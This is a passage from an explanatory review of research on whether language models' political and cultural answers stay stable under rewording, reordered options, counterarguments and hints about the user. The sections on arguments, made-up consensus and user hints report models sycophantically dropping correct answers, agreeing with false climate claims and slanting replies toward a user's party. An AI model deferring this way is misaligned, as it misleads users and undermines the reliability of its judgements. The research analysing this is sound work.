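Among 33 models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every variant, kappa averaged 0.77 for the three rewordings, 0.72 without the role-play and 0.62 when the model answered as an LLM. For a model that supports about half of the policies, these values mean that roughly 11, 13 and 17 of the 92 answers changed. Chance explains little of this, because repeating an identical prompt gave a median kappa above 0.95.

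Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models look similarly partisan under all these framings. That is plausible, but kappa measures agreement on single questions, not the stability of the total. If the 11 changes were equally likely to go either way, the share of liberal answers would typically move by three or four percentage points, compared with 12 if they all went the same way. A more direct test would recalculate each model's political score under every variant. The kappa values do provide some of the evidence on 2026 models that the item-level studies lacked, but they show only the effect of rewording the instruction, since the policy questions stayed the same.

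The averages leave out models that often declined to take a side, including all five Gemini models. Including them lowers average kappa to 0.62 without the role-play and 0.53 when the model answers as an LLM. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a side under both the original and the reworded prompt on 87% of the questions when the rewording kept the voter role, but on only 2% when the rewording dropped it. In such cases, the new prompt removes the measured leaning without reversing it. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a kappa of 0.31 when it answered as an LLM. On the 61% of questions where it took a side both times, its kappa was 0.84, so most of the disagreement came from replies that took no side.

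Shuffling the answer options had little effect on most models but a large effect on a few. On the 2022 survey questions, kappa was above 0.75 for most models, 0.53 for Mistral Nemo and about zero for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. A version of Mistral Nemo without chat training chose whichever of "Support" and "Oppose" came first, for every policy. If it were tested in only one order, its left-right score would depend entirely on how many of the policies were liberal.

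A stable overall score can hide strong positions that offset each other. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. A rewording that changed only its answers on policing, or a questionnaire with fewer questions about the police, could therefore make it look more liberal overall.

How models rank from liberal to conservative can also change with the questions and the role they are given. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it voted on bills as a member of Congress and among the most liberal when it answered the survey as a voter. It took a side under both the original and the reworded survey prompts on only 19% of the questions, so its ranking as a voter may be unreliable.

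### Thousands of motions and thousands of personas

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* tests rewording on many more items, using 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament and 10,584 from the Norwegian. The models vote "for" or "against" each motion. A regression trained on the parties' votes then uses each model's votes to place it on an economic left-right axis and a cultural axis, on which political scientists have already rated the parties. The prompt variants add detail, reverse the order of "for" and "against", or replace those labels with pairs such as "agree" and "disagree".

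Small models changed some of their votes, but the study describes their political positions as "nearly unchanged", as the cancellation calculation would predict. Even if 20% of the Dutch votes flipped at random, the share of votes in favour would typically move by only 0.9 percentage points. The regression weights some motions more than others, which weakens the cancellation, but averaging over thousands of motions should still cancel most unrelated flips.

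The result is also more convincing for wording than for labels. One variant asks whether a motion is "favorable" or "detrimental", which is a different question from whether to vote for it. If the positions held even after that change, as the study reports, ordinary paraphrases are unlikely to move them much. But a model that always voted "for" would be just as stable, and its position would be close to those of the parties that support the most motions.

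In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models complete the Political Compass Test while playing synthetic characters, such as a historian from Ankara who specialises in Turkish journalism. For 20,000 of these personas, they compared the original prompt with three other orders of the answer options and three other instructions. Each axis of the test runs from −10 to 10. The table shows how far the average position moved for four of the models.

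| Model | Options reordered | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Larger models were generally steadier than smaller ones when the order of the options changed, but not when the instruction changed. On a combined stability score, where 1 means no change, the Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters both scored 0.80 under the new instructions. Averaging over 20,000 personas removes most random variation, so these shifts come from systematic effects of the prompt.

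For the three large models, the shifts from rewording were smaller than the average distance from a persona's position to the centre of all positions, which was about 1.3 to 1.4 points. They were also much smaller than the 2.4 points by which Röttger and colleagues' rewordings moved another Mistral model on the economic axis. Bernardelle and colleagues found that differences between models in how widely their answers were spread largely persisted under the new instructions.

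However, the instructions weren't quite equivalent, because one told the model "You are" the persona and another asked which position the persona "would most likely take". Someone playing a historian might answer differently from someone predicting what a historian would say. The test also measures how consistently a model plays many characters, which may differ from how consistently it answers without a role.

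### Reversing the scale and asking for numbers

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability when they changed the answer format. They tested five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) on 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four possible answers, such as "Very important" to "Not at all important". They reversed the order of the scale, or asked for only an answer's number instead of its full text. They then converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how much the average moved.

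Changing the format often moved a model's average by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between 15 countries. A study that reported which country a model resembled could therefore get a different result just by reversing the scale.

One step on the four-point scale is 0.33, so 0.114 is only about a third of a step, but moving the average that far takes a net shift of one step in the same direction on about 62 of the 180 questions. Independent flips would hardly ever produce such a shift, which suggests a shared bias, such as a preference for low numbers or the first option.

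This yardstick is demanding because disagreements among a country's people partly cancel out in its average. Two countries can have similar averages even when the people in each disagree strongly. It is reasonable for comparing a model with countries, but a shift of 0.114 doesn't mean that the model has moved as far as one typical person differs from another.

As printed, the formula for the shift multiplies each average by that format's share of the sample before subtracting one from the other. This would halve the true difference if the samples were the same size, and could show a difference between identical averages if they weren't. Khan and colleagues describe the measure as the absolute difference between the averages, so the formula may just be badly written, but the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

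### Choosing between cover letters

Khan and colleagues also tested whether models show stable cultural preferences in a practical task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs with contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The pairs covered six *cultural dimensions* defined by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, with 100 pairs for each. The models then rated the letters, and the researchers varied how they asked:

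| Change in the method | Range of effects across the six dimensions |
|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| A scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Acting as hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.06 to 0.37 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or only the rating | 0.02 to 0.77 |

Preferences ran from −1 to 1. The effects in the last two rows aren't strictly comparable, because those for the three roles are standard deviations and those for the reasoning test are differences between averages. Even so, asking for reasons had a large effect on some dimensions, especially the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, where the effect was largest.

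Only some of these changes should leave the answer the same. Changing the length of the scale should, because it affects only the format. A job applicant and a hiring manager might reasonably want different things from a letter, although Khan and colleagues chose the roles on the assumption that they would not. Writing out reasons may also change the answer by leading to a more considered judgement.

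The statistics for the reasoning test also need caution because an effect of 0.298 on the preference for avoiding uncertainty was not statistically significant, while some effects smaller than 0.05 from changing the scale were. Unequal sample sizes could explain the discrepancy if the researchers used their formula as printed.

### Adding the option of no preference

Mazeika and colleagues claim that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their nationality. They asked the model to choose between two outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or a number in another. From many such choices they derived "exchange rates", in which GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

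Khan and colleagues suspected that this ranking depended on the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries, in both orders and three times each, at temperature 1. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model again favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", the model chose it in every comparison, so every country received the same score.

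This shows that the ranking depends on forcing a choice, but not that the ranking is meaningless. If GPT-4o had picked sides at random, the countries' average scores would have been about equal. Any bias toward the first country listed would have cancelled out, because each pair appeared in both orders. The forced answers therefore probably reflect some regular association with the countries, though they don't show how strong it is.

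The neutral answers are just as open to interpretation. GPT-4o may have no preference when it can decline to choose, or its training may have taught it that all lives are equal without removing the association that appears when it has to choose. The two formats are relevant to different uses. A chatbot that can refuse to rank lives will probably do so, but a program that requires the model to select one patient or one region may still produce the forced-choice ranking.

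The re-run also differs from the original study in its analysis. It averages ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to the choices to estimate how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another. The re-run therefore confirms that GPT-4o gives unequal answers when forced to choose, but doesn't test those exchange rates.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from how the scores combine answers. A political questionnaire usually contains some statements that the left supports and some that the right supports, so a model's tendency to agree partly cancels out in the total. Khan and colleagues arranged all their answer scales in the same direction and averaged answers on many subjects. A model that drifts toward the positive end of every scale would show a large shift on this measure, even if its cultural or political leaning hardly changed.

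The number of questions also matters. The survey that Khan and colleagues used for Hofstede's six dimensions has 24 questions, four for each dimension. If each question had only two possible answers and 20% of the answers flipped at random, the share on one side would typically move by 22 percentage points with four questions, compared with 0.9 points with the 2,701 Dutch motions. The dimensions are also only weakly related to each other. When Khan and colleagues grouped countries by only one or two dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six hardly better than chance, whether the answers came from people or from models answering on the countries' behalf. Answers to questions on a left-right scale are more closely related. Among US voters, a single left-right dimension accounted for 32% of the variation in answers to the 46 questions from 2022 that Aldahoul and colleagues used.

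Wording can matter as well as format. The large models in Bernardelle and colleagues' test shifted more when the instruction changed than when the options were reordered. Those models answered in words, such as "Strongly agree". When a model answers with a number, the correct number depends on the scale, and reversing the scale changes what each number means. Reordering could therefore be more harmful with numbers than with words, but a direct comparison would need the same models and questions for both.

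Some conclusions also need more precision than others. On the US voters' scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2, and every model scored below zero. A moderate shift would leave many of these models on the Democratic side. Showing that a model is closer to Japan than to France takes much more precision, because countries' average answers are so close together. Rankings can also stay the same when scores change, if the new prompt moves all the models by about the same amount, though models with similar scores may still change places.

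The age of the models explains less than one might expect. Khan and colleagues' models date from 2024 and early 2025, and *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* uses models that are older or much smaller than today's leading ones. If newer models were steadier, their scores in the US voter survey should be higher. The kappa values for three pairs of models from the same developers don't show a consistent improvement:

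| Model | Instruction reworded | Role-play dropped | Answering as an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Mistral Small, September 2024 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small, March 2026 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

The newer OpenAI and Mistral models were less consistent than the older ones, while the newer Llama model was more consistent. Some of these differences may come from how evenly each model divides its answers rather than how many answers changed. Refusals don't explain GPT-5.4's lower scores, because it took a side on nearly every question under every framing. There was no question on which Gemini 3.1 Pro took a side under both the original prompt and a variant, so this test can't show whether it has a stable leaning.

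## Prompts that add an argument, a framing or a hint about the user

The tests so far tried to reword the prompt without changing the information in it. Other tests add something to the prompt, such as an argument against the model's answer, a statement that a policy is already in force, or a remark like "I am a Democrat". A changed answer is harder to interpret in these tests, because the addition may be a good reason to change it.

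Suppose a model supports a ban on cars in the city centre. A user replies, "I disagree. A ban would cut off disabled residents who can't use the buses", and the model now opposes the ban. It may have *updated*, meaning the content of the argument changed its answer. It may have *deferred* to the user, which researchers usually call *sycophancy*, and would have given way to anyone who disagreed, with or without a reason. Or its position may have been *unstable*, so that asking the question again would often have produced a different answer anyway.

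### Controls for the three explanations

For a factual claim, Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable update:

odds after = odds before × P(argument | claim is true) / P(argument | claim is false)

Suppose a model considers a claim 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. It then reads an argument that it would be three times as likely to come across if the claim were false. The odds should fall to 4/3, or a probability of about 57%, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. A bare "I disagree" from a stranger should usually have a smaller effect. Opinions have no true answer for an argument to be evidence of, so this calculation doesn't apply to them directly, but a few comparisons can still separate the explanations:

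| What the researcher adds | If the model updates | If the model defers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt again) | No change | No change |
| "I disagree", with no reason | Little change | Moves toward the user |
| An argument, with no sign that the user accepts it | Moves if the argument is good | Little change |
| A weak or a strong argument from the user | Moves further for the strong one | Moves about equally for both |
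| Equally strong arguments for both sides | Little net change | Little change |

A model that is merely unstable would change its answer about equally often in every row, including the first, which measures the noise floor.

These controls aren't perfect. Disagreement can be evidence, so a model that changes its answer to a medical question when a doctor disagrees isn't necessarily sycophantic. It is also hard to show that two arguments are equally strong. A researcher could measure how far each one moves a group of undecided people, but arguments that move people equally may have unequal effects on a model. And since the common political arguments probably appear many times in a model's training data, a familiar argument should shift the model's answers less than it would shift the views of a person who had never heard it.

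### Arguments about politics

*PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) tested whether models keep their political positions when the prompt includes an argument. It gave 12 models 19 statements from the economic part of the Political Compass Test, each on a different topic. The models replied in free text at temperature zero to each statement alone, with a supporting argument and with a counterargument. DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions, and a smaller language model classified each reply as agreement or disagreement. A position counted as stable if the arguments did not change it.

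Left-leaning models had unstable positions on 52% of the topics and right-leaning models on 42%. These rates may not apply to current chatbots, because most of the models had 13 billion parameters or fewer and Kabir and colleagues had created three of the right-leaning ones by fine-tuning. A model's overall leaning was a poor predictor of its position on a single topic, since the left-leaning models took right-wing positions on 27.6% of the topics.

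Persuasion may not explain all of this instability. To produce a counterargument, the researchers had DeepSeek negate the statement and add a reason to agree with the negation. A model that agrees with every statement would accept both "The rich are too highly taxed" and "The rich are not too highly taxed", and would count as unstable even if the argument had no effect on it. Ceron and colleagues, and Elkins and Chun, found that models often mishandle negation even without an argument. A fourth condition with only the negated statement would show how much the argument contributes.

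Kabir and colleagues also had ten of the models answer each bare statement 20 times, and measured how much the replies varied in meaning. Given one stable and one unstable position, this measure identified the unstable one 54% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. So positions that already varied were somewhat more likely to change under argument, and the researchers found that fine-tuning changed unstable positions more easily too. That fits the instability explanation, but it also fits updating, because people are easier to persuade on questions they are unsure about.

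*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* includes one of the missing controls, a prompt with arguments for both sides. The researchers tested nine models on 24 political issues. For each of the 216 combinations, they took the model's majority stance over three wordings of a direct question and compared it with the majority stance after each change to the prompt. A one-sentence argument against the model's stance changed it in 45 combinations, and arguments for both sides changed it in 37.

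If the models had been updating on the content of the arguments, the two-sided prompt should have had a much smaller effect than the one-sided prompt. It didn't, probably in part because the models' answers were unstable. The models ran at a temperature of 0.9, and even without any argument, at least one of the three direct wordings produced the opposite stance in 42 of the 216 combinations. A majority vote hides many of these disagreements, but a second run of the direct questions would have shown how many majorities change by chance.

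Some prompts also changed the question itself. For Crimea, the direct question was about who owns it and the two-sided prompt was about who *should* own it, so a model could reasonably answer them differently. The reversed questions, which changed the stance in 27 combinations, have the same problem. "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" became "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?", and someone can answer yes to both.

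In one example, GPT-5 does seem to respond to the argument. Asked whether demands for democracy had triggered the Arab Spring, it said yes and added that unemployment and corruption had intensified the anger. After a brief counterargument, it said that corruption and unemployment had driven the uprisings and that democracy was not the main motivation. The two replies gave much the same facts but weighted them differently. On a question about the main cause of a revolution, that could be reasonable reconsideration, or it could mean that GPT-5 defends whichever answer the prompt suggests. The test doesn't show whether an argument in the other direction would have changed its answer back.

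### Arguments against a correct answer

Questions with an answer key make it easier to tell whether a changed answer is an improvement. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested seven models on 2,052 questions from MMLU, the academic test that several paraphrase studies also used. They first had a model write an argument for a wrong option. In a new session, a model answered the question. If the answer was right, they showed it the argument after the words "However, this reasoning supports another choice as correct" and had it answer again. The prompt did not say that the user disagreed, because they wanted to separate the effect of an argument from that of social pressure.

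When the models faced arguments they had written themselves, the share of correct answers they changed ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1 changed 23.4%. Within the Qwen family, the rate fell from 64.3% at 4 billion parameters to 39.3% at 9 billion and 17.5% at 35 billion. But Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer almost twice as often as the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to mislead.

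On average, the length of the argument hardly mattered. One-sentence arguments overturned 48.4% of correct answers and ten-sentence arguments overturned 50.2%. If models were weighing the reasons, a developed argument might persuade them noticeably more often than a single sentence, although a longer argument for a wrong answer also has more room for visible mistakes. The two smaller Qwen models, however, changed their answers about ten percentage points more often after the longest arguments.

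A second comparison kept the argument the same and added a note saying that the model had written it in an earlier session. This raised the flip rate in every model, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points in the smallest Qwen model. The note might count as evidence for the argument, since a model that usually gets such questions right has some reason to trust its earlier reasoning. But the model had just answered the question correctly in the current session, so the earlier reasoning should at most carry the same weight as the current answer.

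The quality of the arguments also affected the flip rate. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the argument that had changed the answers of the most models, and using these arguments raised the average flip rate from 50.2% to 61.5%. Some of that gain comes from choosing the arguments after seeing their effects. The models that were hardest to mislead generally wrote the most misleading arguments. Even so, the choice of challenged model explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates between models, sources and subjects, compared with only 12% for the choice of model that wrote the argument.

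The design still lacks a control that challenges the answer without giving an argument. The phrase "supports another choice as correct" suggests that the first answer was wrong, and a model might change its answer in response to it even if the argument were irrelevant. Nikeghbal and colleagues also didn't test whether a good argument corrects a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score even if it kept wrong answers when the user was right.

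The flip rate ranged from 20.9% for elementary mathematics to 80.8% for "moral disputes". Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that plausible counterarguments are easier to construct for questions that depend on interpretation. If so, opinions would be especially easy to change, but the moral questions in MMLU have official answers, so the 80.8% figure doesn't estimate the flip rate for questions on which people just disagree.

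### Doubt, authority and made-up consensus

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta compared challenges with and without an argument on the same items. Their *Wiggle Framework* tests LLM judges. Nine models each performed 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic or whether a person had written it. To measure the noise floor, they repeated the prompt, added a random string of characters to it, or swapped the order of two arguments. They left out paraphrases because these can subtly change the meaning. Averaged over the three tests, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

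The researchers then challenged the first verdict in several ways, for up to ten turns. The table shows how often judges with two possible verdicts had changed sides:

| Challenge | After one turn | After ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Appeal to an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Invented agreement among reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% |
| A language model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% |

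Every kind of challenge had a much larger effect than the mechanical changes, so instability alone doesn't explain the results. After one turn, the effect of a counterargument was only about five points larger than that of mild doubt, and after ten turns it was slightly smaller. The claim that three independent reviewers disagreed had a larger effect than either. That suggests deference, but the judges couldn't know the reviewers were fictional, and changing the verdict might have been sensible if three competent reviewers really had disagreed.

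Arguments had more effect when judges rated items from 1 to 5 and only changes of two points or more counted. After one turn, mild doubt changed 0.5% of these verdicts, a counterargument changed 5.8%, and the invented consensus changed 22%. The balance between updating and deference therefore depends on the answer scale as well as the model.

A low noise floor doesn't guarantee stable verdicts under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts under the mechanical tests, fewer than any other judge, but 44% under sustained pressure. Mild doubt and a claim of consensus often changed the verdicts on different items, with a rank correlation of only 0.36. Disagreement among the nine judges before any challenge was the best predictor of which items' verdicts would change.

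Under the scripted challenges, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct label. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, but the share also depends on how often the judges were right to begin with. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 items, then changes six right verdicts and four wrong ones. It is more likely to change a wrong verdict (20%) than a right one (7.5%), yet 60% of its changes are for the worse and its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. Separate flip rates for initially right and initially wrong verdicts would show whether the judges were also more likely to change the wrong ones.

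The researchers also chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by the scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader was just as effective. The researchers did not compare these results with how people respond to the same pressure.

Plain disagreement also seems enough to change many factual answers. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes a University College London study for UNESCO, presented in November 2026. The models answered climate science questions correctly about 90% of the time, but repeated disagreement from the user lowered their accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points. Eight in ten of the answers that became wrong changed at the first mild objection. These questions are well settled, so there was little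 reason to change the answers. As with *Who Flips?*, it would help to know how readily the models change wrong answers when a user objects.

### Existing policies and new ones

A prompt can also add information by saying which option is already in place. Wynes, Shah and Milardović tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer in one prompt asked whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against it. In the paired prompt, the pause was already policy and the staffer asked whether to repeal it. The same chatbot advised keeping it.

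The researchers combined four topics, three user roles and two phrasings into 24 scenarios. They set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100 and described each policy once as new and once as existing, which made 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 replies from six chatbots. A separate AI model sorted the replies, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. On average, the chatbots recommended a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation came from differences between the chatbots.

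The study also reports the effect as an odds ratio of 7.5, which Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) turns into "7.5 times more likely". The recommendation was in fact about twice as likely. The rounded percentages give an odds ratio of

(0.70/0.30) / (0.34/0.66) = 4.5

so the published figure probably comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between scenarios or models, which usually gives a larger ratio than the overall percentages do.

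This preference for the status quo may be reasonable. Firms and residents may have adapted to an existing policy, repealing it takes time and money, and someone presumably had reasons for introducing it. A cautious adviser might therefore want stronger evidence for a change in either direction. To test this explanation, a researcher could state in the prompt that switching would take no time or money and that officials chose the current policy at random. If the preference remained, it would be harder to justify. Researchers could also use the percentages to calculate how large a loss of emissions savings a chatbot will accept to keep the status quo, which would be easier to interpret than an odds ratio.

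The answers may also reflect a bias towards answering "no". "No" preserves the current situation whether the question is "Should we introduce the pause?" or "Should we repeal the pause?" In a study of moral advice described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models tended to recommend inaction and also to answer "no", even when a logically equivalent wording made "yes" the matching answer. Asking "Should we keep the pause?" would separate a bias towards "no" from a bias towards existing policies, because "yes" would then be the answer that keeps the policy.

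### Questions with a political slant

AI companies use slanted questions to test their own models for political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five versions range from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. A language model then grades the replies for several kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side of an issue. OpenAI reported little bias in replies to neutral questions, more in replies to charged ones, and the most in replies to strongly liberal ones.

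Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. A language model compares the two replies for even-handedness, and also checks whether each acknowledges opposing views and whether the chatbot refused. The two replies should reach opposite conclusions, because the user asked for them, but the quality of the help should stay the same. A drift score based on stated positions would therefore wrongly count the opposite conclusions as a flip.

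Both tests rely on the grader. *Jagged Judges* included paired political prompts of this kind, with separate questions about hedging and refusal. After repeated claims that other reviewers disagreed, the judges reversed 54% of their two-way verdicts on hedging and 69% of those on refusals. This suggests that a grader often lacks a firm basis for deciding whether a political reply is hedged, which is a reason to compare several graders' verdicts with people's. The figures are not error rates for an ordinary test, where nobody argues with the grader.

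### Hints about who is asking

A user's stated politics can influence an answer even when the prompt contains no argument or slanted question. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put 573 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They combined each question with 22 prompt variations, some of which added a sentence such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". These additions changed the answers of every model they examined to some degree. Replies from Gemini models changed most, followed by those from Claude and then GPT models.

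Because they ran the prompts daily, Cen and colleagues also saw the models' replies change over time, both gradually and suddenly, and some changes didn't coincide with any announced update. Researchers should therefore ask the plain question and the version with the hint on the same day. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also now old.

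The language of a prompt can also hint at the user's nationality. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* asked seven models about disputes between countries with different languages, and the stance reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Türkiye's when asked in Turkish. The reversal could come from the training text in each language, or the model may have inferred the user's nationality from the language and given the answer that user would prefer. Asking the question in English, with the user saying they are Greek, would help distinguish the two explanations.

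Some hints ought to affect the answer. In the study by Wynes, Shah and Milardović, the chatbots were about four times as likely to recommend an electric car to a user whose previous car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative. This may be flattery of the user's taste, but someone who has owned an electric car probably has somewhere to charge one. A user's political party is less relevant to a question about what a candidate has promised.

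In real accounts, such hints come from earlier conversations. Researchers at Princeton studied this in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), whose results are preliminary. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted each question four times in the participant's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Participants told the researchers their party, but ChatGPT wasn't given this information by the researchers.

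Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory. An answer with memory and one without it differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did (p < 0.001). That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

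Memory could produce this difference just by making the answers more varied, without moving them in a consistent direction. The answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party (p < 0.05), but the evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence that memory had some effect. Both effects are small on average, though single answers sometimes differed much more. One Democrat who asked about Michigan's Senate race got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with memory, which recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, both with memory on.

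Most of the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. This makes it hard to tell whether ChatGPT is deferring to users' politics or giving them relevant information. If its memory includes that a user works in a car factory, an answer about tariffs that focuses on car factories may be more useful to them but also be rated more partisan. To isolate the effect of politics, researchers could create test accounts whose stored memories are identical except for the user's party. They would also need to control for the user's name and approximate location, which ChatGPT often has access to even when memory is off. If those details already influence the answers, comparing memory on with memory off will miss part of the effect of personalisation.

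## What a drift score does and does not show about reliability

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it captures what researchers claim it captures. A drift score measures one kind of reliability: how closely a model's answers agree when the prompt is reworded. Researchers cannot conclude from the score alone that a model has no real position on a tax, for example, or that it would act on the position it states.

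### When the answer changes

High drift is weak evidence that a model has no position. The model's top answers may have been nearly tied. As Hua and colleagues argue, the scoring program may also have misread replies in some formats. Or the model may make the same underlying estimate each time but apply a different cut-off for each wording.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one such estimate could explain a model's answers to many prompts. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. For every case, 16 prompts asked for a probability, a rating or a decision. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical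 model in which a single number z, between 0 and 1, governs all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision under prompt j,

logit P(yes) = a(j) + b(j) × logit(z)

Here a(j) and b(j) depend on the prompt, and z depends on the case. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely when logit(z) = −a(j)/b(j), so the cut-off can differ between prompts.

Suppose a bet wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Taking the bet gains points on average whenever the event's probability is above one third, so it should lead to the same decision as an instruction to act above 33%. If a language model's cut-off is 0.33 for the instruction but 0.5 for the bet, then at z = 0.4 it will act on the instruction and refuse the bet. A researcher would record a flip, although anyone who knew z and the two cut-offs could have predicted both answers. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often had a higher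 cut-off for bets, while the strongest models showed hardly any of this effect.

They also estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much harder to predict. Answers about these cases are probably easier to predict than opinions would be, because some patients are plainly at higher risk than others and any sensible prompt will reveal that. But the approach could also work for opinions if z stood for support for a policy and each wording had its own cut-off. If the answers to half the wordings failed to predict the answers to the other half, there would be little reason to say that the model has a position on those items.

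### When the answer stays the same

A model can also give the same answer every time without responding to the question. Alexander and Kling (2026) found a clear case of this in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, using a method from economics. Economists often ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river. They can't check the answers against a true value, so they change something that should matter, such as the price quoted, and see whether the answers move in the right direction.

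Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey on water quality in US rivers. Each model advised a household of four with a stated income, and voted yes or no on a policy that would cost the household a tax of between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. In the first round, with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 runs, whatever the tax. Yet when Alexander and Kling asked it for the highest tax that a household earning $100,000 should accept, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, far below the $3,000 it had recommended that the poorer household accept.

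A drift test would have given those 600 votes a perfect score. A tendency to say yes could explain them, but a preference for the first option could not, because the prompt listed "No" first. Alexander and Kling had not yet tried the reverse order.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did respond to the tax, and their shares of yes votes fell to 0% and 8% at $3,000. The amounts they were willing to recommend also never fell when the household's income rose or when the policy cleaned up a larger area that included the original one. This makes their votes more credible as judgements about the policy, but they could still be wrong. At an income of $75,000, the values implied by Sonnet 5's votes were about four times the average among human respondents, and Terra's were about six times the average. The human average isn't the correct answer either. Alexander and Kling point out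 that a model could pass every test by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income.

A political questionnaire could include similar checks. A ban on cars that exempts ambulances should receive at least as much support as one that doesn't, and support for a new tram line should fall as its cost rises. A model that always picks the first option, or always refuses, will fail such a check even if its answers stay the same when the questions are reworded.

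A stock reply that a model learned in training is harder to classify. If a model always says it supports free speech, the reply predicts what it will say next time, which is some reason to call it a position. But the reply may not predict whether the model would help a user write a complaint demanding that a library remove a book. The researcher has to test that request as well.

When a question has a correct answer, a model with low drift can still get it wrong, because it may have learned a popular misconception that it repeats in every wording. Confidence in an answer to one wording also doesn't show that the answer is stable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how strongly a model endorses a statement from how stable that endorsement is within its wider set of beliefs, and treats stability as an addition to measures of accuracy and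 uncertainty.

### Does an answer that depends on wording count as a position?

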